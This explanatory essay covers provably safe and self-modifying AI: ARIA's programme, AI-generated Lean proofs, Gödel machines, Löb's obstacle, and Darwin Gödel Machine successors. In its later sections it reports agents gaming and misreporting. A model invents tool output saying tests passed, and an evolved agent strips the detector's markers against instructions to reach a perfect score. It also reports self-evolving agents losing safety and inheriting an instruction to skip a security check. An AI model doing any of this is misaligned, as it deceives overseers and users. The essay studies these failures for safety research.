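These replies are convincing for pumps, power grids and aircraft. They are much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody can put a useful limit on what those people will do with its answers.

Another difficulty is political. A guarantee protects people only from the systems it covers, and a developer can always release an AI without one.

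### What became of the British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

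The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI. He thought general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million for that work went into tools for modelling and proof instead.

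The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

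ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now mostly uses AI to verify ordinary software. This is less ambitious than proving a general AI safe, but more likely to succeed, because people have already verified important software by hand.

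### What cheap proofs change

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs may access. The owners of the file-tidying assistant rely on this kind of software when they assume the system enforces its permissions correctly. According to the team's 2009 paper, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 and the rest into general tools. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a helicopter.

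AI has since made proofs take far less human work. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines for the proof assistant Lean in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant to do the same work.

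Two months later the job took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general-purpose tools. The agents in the first project wrote about six billion tokens, which would cost around $240,000 at Fable 5.2's list price, not counting the text they read.

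Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even larger project, which formalized the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. One was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided it with a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Nine days after announcing this proof, the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

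The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the agents had detailed human proofs of both theorems to follow, whereas the seL4 team had to work out for itself why its code was correct. Still, a drop from years to days could make it routine to prove a program correct again after every edit, which matters for any system that must prove a self-modification safe before making it.

Using agents to write proofs helps less with verifying neural networks than with verifying software like seL4, which mainly took human labour that agents can replace. Verification with Reluplex mainly took computing time to go through the cases, and adding agents doesn't reduce the number of cases.

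### Checking what the theorem says

A theorem can be misstated, just as the softbot's rule about files was. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, no natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To guard against this kind of mistake, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's main library, which human experts check.

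Few statements are that short. The classification's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If one definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean should reject any proof of it.

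Safety rules don't have this protection. A rule that is too weak is still true of the system and is usually easier to prove. The verifier would not warn the owners of the storm-water tank that their rule allows the pump to flood the street.

A label such as "checked in Lean" can mislead in simpler ways too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard found that the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a proof checker accept a false statement.

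In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new tools but are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They warn that formalisation done poorly will at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

AI can also draft specifications and look for cases that the owners overlooked, and ARIA is paying for tools that do this. But Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. An AI agent could probably rewrite the tank's proof for a new pump in minutes, but someone would still have to measure how much water the inlet pipe can carry and decide where the pump may send it.

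## A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

AI agents can now write long proofs in days, so a program could in principle require a proof before every change to its own code. Schmidhuber described such a design in *Gödel Machines* (2003), long before it was practical. A Gödel machine may replace any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, but it must first prove that making the change is worth more than carrying on without it.

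"Worth more" has an exact meaning here because the designers supply a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each possible state of the machine and its surroundings. Schmidhuber's main example is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

The initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning program, however poor. The other is the proof searcher.

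### From axioms to the switch

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write in advance. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, the axioms describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the rewards, and the cost of each computation
- the environment, as far as anyone knows how it responds
- the starting contents of the memory, which include the software itself
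- the utility function

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs line by line. They can add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, but they have no instruction for adding a line that doesn't follow. They can also record part of the machine's memory as a fact, unless reading that part would change it. A rewrite then takes four steps:

1. One of these programs writes a candidate for the new software.
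2. It proves the target theorem, which states that at some time t, the utility of switching to the candidate is greater than the utility of not switching.
3. A checking routine recognises the theorem and confirms that there is enough time left before t.
4. The routine changes a "switch bit" from 0 to 1, waits until t has passed and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite all the software.

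Suppose the machine has a million steps left, and pressing a lever earns one unit of reward per step, the most that any step can earn. The initial program is in a setup phase that will earn nothing for another 400,000 steps. A candidate needs one step to take over and then presses the lever continuously. Switching now earns 999,999 units. If the machine doesn't switch now, it earns nothing in this step, and any later switch takes at least one more step, so it can earn at most 999,998. This comparison is a short proof of the target theorem.

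"Not switching" includes everything the searcher might find later, so the machine can't accept a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would be worth more. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that, for any formally specified utility function, if the axioms are consistent, starting the proved rewrite is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The theorem doesn't imply that the new software is the best possible.

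Axioms can also be consistent and still wrong about the world, like the softbot's list of effects. A machine with the axiom "copying a file to tape never fails" could prove that it should copy every file and delete the originals, even if the tape drive is broken.

### The cost of the search

The initial searcher tries proof-writing programs in phases. If programs are strings of bits, a program of length L gets 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps in phase i, so shorter programs get more time. Suppose a 30-bit program can prove a useful target theorem in 1,000 steps. It gets enough time to finish in phase 40. By the end of that phase, the searcher has used at most 2⁴¹ steps, which take about 37 minutes at a billion steps per second. If the program needs 100 bits, the search could take up to 2¹¹¹ steps, or about 80 quadrillion years at the same speed.

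Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity, meaning it is slower than the fastest suitable proof-writing program by at most a constant factor. In the second case, that constant is about 2¹⁰⁰. The machine can also improve the searcher, but the old searcher must first find a proof that the new one is better.

A builder today could start with an AI model that is good at writing proofs, which would remove much of this work. The builder would still have to write axioms about the environment, which is as hard here as it was for the storm-water tank.

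### Improvements without a proof

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements cannot be proved from the machine's axioms, and some of these may be about useful rewrites. The machine has to ignore those rewrites. For some specially constructed environments and utility functions, it can never prove any target theorem. It also misses any improvement whose proof is too long for its memory or remaining time.

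Schmidhuber does not consider this a serious loss, arguing that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems wrong, because people often adopt unproved improvements after testing them. Schmidhuber's own earlier learning programs measured whether their self-modifications had increased their rate of reward and undid those that hadn't.

Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem does not restrict the machine to proving trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime meets finitely many events. It may also be easy to prove which of two options is better without calculating the value of either. For example, a rewrite that takes a second and doubles the speed of a subroutine for the next hundred years is clearly worthwhile if the subroutine is useful.

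Nobody appears to have built a Gödel machine that has improved itself in this way. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine borrows the name but replaces the proof with tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, calls its system an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine, but that system also uses coding agents that edit their own code without proofs of utility.

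### When a rewrite keeps the goal

A Gödel machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. This usually protects the goal. If the assistant's utility is the number of files it tidies, a successor with a different utility function will probably tidy fewer of them.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. Suppose the assistant can tidy ten files a day for 100 days. It can also rewrite its score to award itself a million points a day for doing nothing. There are three ways it might compare these options:

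| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep the score | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever score it will have then | 1,000 | 100 million | rewrite |
| By its present score, but ignoring how a rewrite changes its behaviour | 1,000 | 1,000 | either |
| By its present score, and foreseeing its changed behaviour | 1,000 | 0 | keep |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The ignorant agent has no reason either to change its goal or to keep it, so it may change it by accident. The ability to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic agent. Their proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its code. The second assumption would fail if a stranger offered to tidy 5,000 files in exchange for the rewrite, and the realistic agent would accept.

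Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak showed in 2021 that self-modification can make an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially if the agent sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one. This can happen because a worse version of the agent may then choose still worse modifications.

A realistic agent will preserve its utility function even if the function is flawed, for example because the designers left the backup out of it.

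### Löb's theorem

A machine that approves changes by proof has trouble approving successors that do the same. Suppose the assistant takes an action only if a formal system S proves that the action keeps the backup safe. It has written a successor with the same rule and a faster proof searcher. Every action the successor takes will come with a proof in S that the action is safe. To conclude within S that those actions are safe, the assistant needs the statement "if S proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take.

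Martin Löb proved in 1955 that S can't supply this. Let S be a formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, and let A be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is:

```
if    S proves "if S proves A, then A",
then  S proves A
```

The proof uses Gödel's second theorem. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A". Add the axiom "A is false" to S and call the result S′. Within S′, we can argue that since A is false, S doesn't prove A. But if S doesn't prove A, then adding "A is false" to S creates no contradiction, so S′ is consistent. S′ therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "A is false" contradicts S, which means that S proves A.

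The assistant can thus establish "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that S already proves safe. It can check the successor's proofs one at a time, but it can't approve the successor in advance just because the successor will have proofs.

Schmidhuber argues that any proof of the target theorem automatically shows that a change is good for all the later changes it affects. This is true once such a proof exists, but Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way of finding one if the successor will also rewrite itself based on proofs.

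Limits on memory and time don't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proof searches of limited length. The theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof in S that the other will. If S proves that both cooperate, each program will find the proof it is looking for, and both will cooperate. S can verify this argument, so by Löb's theorem S proves that both cooperate, and therefore both programs cooperate.

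### Three generations of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required the agent to approve a successor without predicting its individual actions, because a more intelligent successor may do things the agent could not have thought of. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had pointed out how hard it is to foresee the actions of a greater intelligence.

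The simplest way to satisfy this requirement is to give each successor a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic. S₁ consists of S₀ and, for every statement A, the axiom "if S₀ proves A, then A". S₂ adds the same axioms about S₁. Three generations of the assistant can then use these systems in reverse order:

| Generation | Reasons in | Can trust proofs in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S₂ | S₁ and S₀ |
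| 2 | S₁ | S₀ |
| 3 | S₀ | neither S₀ nor anything stronger |

Generation 2 acts only if S₁ proves the action safe, and S₂ contains the axiom that whatever S₁ proves is true. Generation 1 can therefore prove in S₂ that everything generation 2 does will be safe, including building generation 3. Generation 2 can approve generation 3 in S₁ in the same way. Generation 3 can still approve ordinary actions and any successor simple enough to analyse directly, but it can't approve a successor merely because it relies on proofs in S₀.

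A family of 1,000 generations would have to start with S₉₉₉. The first agent could instead use a system that contains every Sₙ, which would let it decide the chain's length later. But its first successor would have to use some particular Sₙ, and n would fall by one with each generation after that. Each generation can also prove less than the one that built it, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve.

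### Chains that never run out

An infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can avoid the countdown. Each Tₙ contains ordinary arithmetic and the assumption that if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Tₙ can check the condition by examining finitely many numbers. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so each system can conclude that whatever the next one proves is true. All the systems are then consistent too.

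Consistent systems can still prove false statements, and this sequence does so if the promise covers every kind of statement. Suppose a new version of the assistant takes over each night, and one of them has to press a button at some point. Version n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later version will. Using Tₙ, version n can argue as follows. Version n + 1 will either press the button or leave it because Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later version will press it. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so in both cases a later version presses the button. Every version reaches this conclusion, so none ever presses it.

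*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents the procrastination paradox as the opposite danger to Löb's obstacle. In the paper's model, naive designs either let an agent put off an important task forever (the paradox) or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites (the obstacle).

The paradox does not affect bans such as "no version ever deletes the backup". If some version in the assistant's mathematical model did delete the backup, a system with ordinary arithmetic could prove this by calculating what happens up to that night. If the system also proved that the backup is never deleted, it would contradict itself. Any ban of this kind that a consistent system proves is therefore true in the model. Consistency does not guarantee the same for duties such as "someone eventually presses the button", because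 no single night without a press contradicts the claim that someone eventually will.

Another method from the same line of work uses the same system for every generation and adds an unspecified whole number κ (kappa). If κ is greater than zero, an agent may trust what its successor proves, but with κ − 1 in place of κ. All generations have the same axioms, and those axioms don't specify a number at which trust ends. However, each agent proves only that the goal holds until κ reaches zero, and it can't work out when that will be.

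### Changing the licence to act

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers an agent that may act only if it has proved a statement A. If its assistant reports a proof of A in the same system, the agent still has to check that proof line by line, even though it already knows the result. If it has its own short proof that a proof of A exists, it still can't act on that, even when the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

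The designers can deal with both cases by changing the licence so that a proof of "S proves A" also permits the action. This change relies on the designers' own confidence that S proves only true statements. The agent still can't prove that in S, but it no longer has to. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, similarly proposes that an agent should prove that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of trying to prove safety directly.

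Weaver shows that the new licence does not cover every case. An agent might prove "either A is true or S proves A". Either would permit the action, but the agent may not be able to prove either one separately. It might also prove that, for every night n, S proves the backup safe on night n, but be unable to conclude that the backup is safe every night.

No consistent system that includes arithmetic can always take that last step. Let A(g) be the statement "the number g does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1". S can show that, for every g, it proves A(g). If g does not encode such a proof, S can prove A(g) by checking g. If g does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). If S could then conclude that A(g) holds for every g, it would have proved its own consistency.

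Weaver's solution is to add a predicate, "is assertible", which means roughly that a perfect rational justification exists. The extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. If the original axioms are true, the extended system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. An agent that is allowed to act on "A is assertible" can therefore accept proofs from itself and from others who use the same system.

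In exchange, the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". If it had one, the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" would produce a contradiction. The system also can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. So the agent still can't prove that its proofs are correct. Its designers let it act on something weaker, which is reasonable if they have good reason to trust the axioms.

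### Probabilities in place of proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. So an agent might be 99.99% confident in its successor without having to prove that the successor's reasoning is always right.

Ordinary probability theory does not explain how to be uncertain about mathematics, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to statements before it can prove or disprove them, such as 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of π. The program treats its probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits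 while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the program keeps charging 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a digit is even, and half the digits turn out to be even. A trader who buys every such bet gains an average of 20 cents per bet, and the total grows without limit, so the program must eventually correct the price. The same reasoning gives the program a kind of trust in itself. If its later prices are predictably better than its present ones, it must take them into account now, or a trader could profit from the difference. It also becomes nearly certain that its axioms will produce no contradiction within any given number of steps it can compute, although it can't prove that they never will.

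These guarantees hold in the long run, but according to Demski and colleagues, the program's early beliefs can be almost anything. Accepting successors with less than certainty that they are safe also adds risk with each generation. If each successor has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that 1,000 in a row are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

### Tiling theorems from 2025 and 2026

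Demski and colleagues framed the problem in terms of choices rather than proofs. They define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if agents of that design trust their later selves.

Some well-known decision rules fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. After heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. After tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Willingness to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. An agent that considers only the consequences from now on will refuse to pay after heads. Before the flip, it would therefore prefer to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

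Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, instead chooses whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. One version chooses a complete policy, a list of what to do after every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if utility depends only on outward behaviour, because any policy that includes self-modification leads to the same behaviour as some policy without it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem needed a similar condition, and Demski and colleagues consider something like it unavoidable, since an environment could punish agents for staying the same.

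No real agent could plan its whole life in one calculation, however, and an agent that did would never have to trust a later self. Another of their theorems therefore covers agents that decide one case at a time, without knowing what they will choose later. Its conditions are demanding, since a self-modification may change only one decision and may not force further modifications. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it had found the best option itself. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

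Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes one such paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The earlier work treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always succeed. In the newer paper, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which is more realistic for a robot that might damage its own processor.

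*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, addresses the chess condition. It argues that if the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, the apparent advantage of any self-modification is also at most ε. As the agent learns, this error averages out to zero. But the version that assumes least about the agent's options requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often. The file-tidying assistant can't do that, because it can delete the only backup just once. Demski and colleagues had noted a related problem with learning about modifications that permanently change the agent.

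In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski was still trying to settle on an achievable next theorem.

### Whether real systems need this kind of trust

Critics of this research point out that people trust their own later judgement, and one another's, without running into Löb's theorem. They also argue that an agent can choose successors that are easy to analyse. For instance, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, overestimate the set of groups each action might lead to, and check every path. The agent would reject many safe successors this way, but it needs to find only one that is both safe and better.

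Defenders accept that such checks can work for simple programs, but they are concerned about a long series of increasingly capable systems. Version 1 can't analyze the design of version 1,000,000, because version 999,999 built it using principles beyond version 1's abilities. Version 1 therefore needs a general argument that each version will build only safe successors, and this argument relies on reasoning that version 1 can't check step by step. They also argue that a long series requires extremely reliable approval. If one approved change in a million is harmful, a billion approved changes will include about 1,000 harmful ones.

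This last point is a good argument for proofs but a weaker one for working on Löb's obstacle, because many changes don't affect how the agent reasons. If the assistant replaces its sorting routine, it can prove in S that the new routine always returns the same list as the old one, without proving that S is sound. The obstacle arises when the assistant replaces the part that decides which proofs to accept, or hands that decision to something more capable.

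The general argument is less relevant for now because modern developers, human or AI, make a successor by training a network, not by deducing what billions of new weights should be. Developers don't know which inputs the network will receive or how its training will generalize to them. That uncertainty is much like a scientist's uncertainty about an animal, and a theorem about self-trust would not remove it.

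A method for preserving an AI's goals would also preserve bad goals. If developers manage to train an AI to have good goals, the AI can use and improve the same training methods on its successor. If they fail, it is better that the AI does not know how to pass its goals on.

Demski argued in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that the research is useful even if nobody intends to let an AI modify itself, because it is wise to build safety precautions that the AI won't want to remove. The theorems so far are too idealised to show how to do that for a language model, but the aim is sensible, because a filter is much less secure when the assistant is trying to remove it.

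The assistant's owners can avoid Löb's obstacle by not letting the assistant approve new filters itself. If it proposes one, they can have an independent proof assistant check that the new filter never permits deletion of the backup. They rely on the proof assistant's axioms without a proof that those axioms are sound, as mathematicians do every day.

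## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep what tests well

A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is worthwhile before making it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the rewrite first and then tests it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI agent will help. For example, a new testing tool might suit one setup and confuse the agent in another, and the easiest way to find out is to try it.

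### How the loop works

The machine breeds coding agents, programs that let a language model read files, run commands and edit code. It starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of that agent's descendants. Each round has five steps:

1. A formula picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer.
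3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The formula gives each agent this weight, where *s* is its score between 0 and 1 and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code:

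1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total. With three agents in the archive, the chances might be:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |

The best agent is not the most likely to be chosen here, because the system has already tried four changes to it. Even the worst agent has some chance of being chosen.

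An agent can change its tools, prompts and way of working, all of which are Python code. It can't change the language models, which stay as released, or the outer loop, which includes the formula, the admission rule and the tests. The machine therefore improves only how it uses the models. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the models to future work because of the cost.

### The gains of 2025

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. SWE-bench consists of problems reported in open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to check each fix. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. These results are from 2025, and the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now several generations old.

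Zhang and colleagues also ran three weakened versions of the machine:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every change, scores rose early and then levelled off. Without an archive, one bad change hindered everything after it, and the agents made no progress on Polyglot. Bad changes were common even in the full machine's SWE-bench run, where only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code.

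An archive's best score can never fall, so it will almost certainly rise even if the changes do nothing. If 40 agents all have a true success rate of 20% and each attempts 60 tasks, the best of them will typically score about 32% by luck. The researchers reduced this effect on SWE-bench by testing the leaders on 200 tasks, and the 50% score is far higher than luck would produce. On Polyglot, the winning agent's score fell from 38% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the first agent scored 14.2%, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

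Cheating was also possible because the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no answers copied from the tests. The SWE-bench agent also worked well with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not evolved with, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

The Polyglot agent, which had evolved on tests with o3-mini, improved much less on the first agent when it ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 36.8% against the first agent's 35.6%, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3% against 32.0%. The paper presents this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one percentage point is very weak evidence. Many of the Polyglot changes may only have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

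### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. Each agent's score depended on a detector that relied on markers the agent's own software left in its records whenever a tool really ran.

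One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the fault was still there. Another agent scored 1.67 legitimately, partly by removing invented tool output from the text.

The score alone made the worse repair look better. Zhang and colleagues traced the perfect score to the code change that produced it, and they print that change in full. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such shortcuts were more frequent when they didn't. Hiding the code could not prevent the shortcuts altogether, because the agents could still alter the records that the detector read.

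### Successors in 2026

The step that turned failed tasks into requests was fixed in the 2025 machine, and its designers had written it for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step editable too, so that an agent can rewrite the part of itself that proposes and makes changes. They tried the new system on two tasks besides coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training, for a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores of five runs on new test cases:

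| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First improver makes every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Editable improver, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| 2025 machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The difference between the first row and the last is not statistically significant, so the editable improver roughly matched what human engineers achieved by hand. The zeros also make the gains look larger than they were. The first agent scored 0 on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format. The new system did about as well as its predecessor on coding, with a median of 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

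The strongest evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents comes from a transfer test. The researchers froze improvers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, then tested them on grading Olympiad mathematics. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frozen improvers raised the score by 0.630, while the original improver produced no gain. *Hyperagents* nevertheless states that its results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The language models and tests stayed fixed throughout, as did the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

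Other successors have changed different parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants have done. Luo and colleagues report that its best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, in one run each. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolves its evaluators, but replaces one only if the new evaluator does better against a fixed set of known answers. Its coding agent passed 23 of 28 new tasks, compared with 21 for a version with frozen evaluators, again in one run each. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, changes its own tools while working on a task.

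AIDE² tested recursion more directly. A fixed agent improved a research agent, and then the improved agent took over as the driver, the agent that makes the improvements. It reached 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed driver, and AIDE²'s developers called the result inconclusive. So there is good evidence that agents can rewrite themselves to do better at tasks, but much less evidence that they keep getting better at rewriting themselves.

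### Safety after repeated changes

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their 2025 agents, which ran in isolated environments under time limits. But their main tests measured only coding ability, so a change that made an agent more willing to write malware would not have lowered its score.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of agents that learn by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and saved summaries of strategies from its attempts. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, with and without access to those summaries. Access to the summaries lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

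The model had only collected notes about fixing software. Its weights had not changed, and nobody had attacked its memory. But the comparison was with an agent that had no notes, so it doesn't separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of putting a lot of coding advice in front of the model.

When models changed their own weights, safety declined gradually. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps using a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. They tested the models' responses to harmful requests every 10 steps, and safety trended downwards throughout. A decline like this is easy to miss if each version only has to be about as safe as the one before.

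A third experiment gave agents invented histories in which some action had earned good feedback. For example, a customer-service agent whose memory showed that refunds pleased customers began offering refunds that nobody had requested. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the past feedback against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the 40 cases to tempt the models, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

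Unsafe changes can also outlast their cause. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the *Hyperagents* system. They planted tasks that were easier to solve by skipping a standard security check that confirms a website's identity. The improver responded with a standing instruction to skip the check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A clean benchmark can't be expected to remove a bad instruction if following it doesn't lower the score.

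Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use "evolutionary safety" for the study of how safety properties survive, weaken or recover as a system builds on its own changes. Their September survey describes six recurring problems:

- an agent's priorities shift away from what its designers intended
- later changes build on earlier errors
- false or harmful material enters the stored experience
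- a constraint weakens while performance improves
- the criteria for choosing changes become distorted
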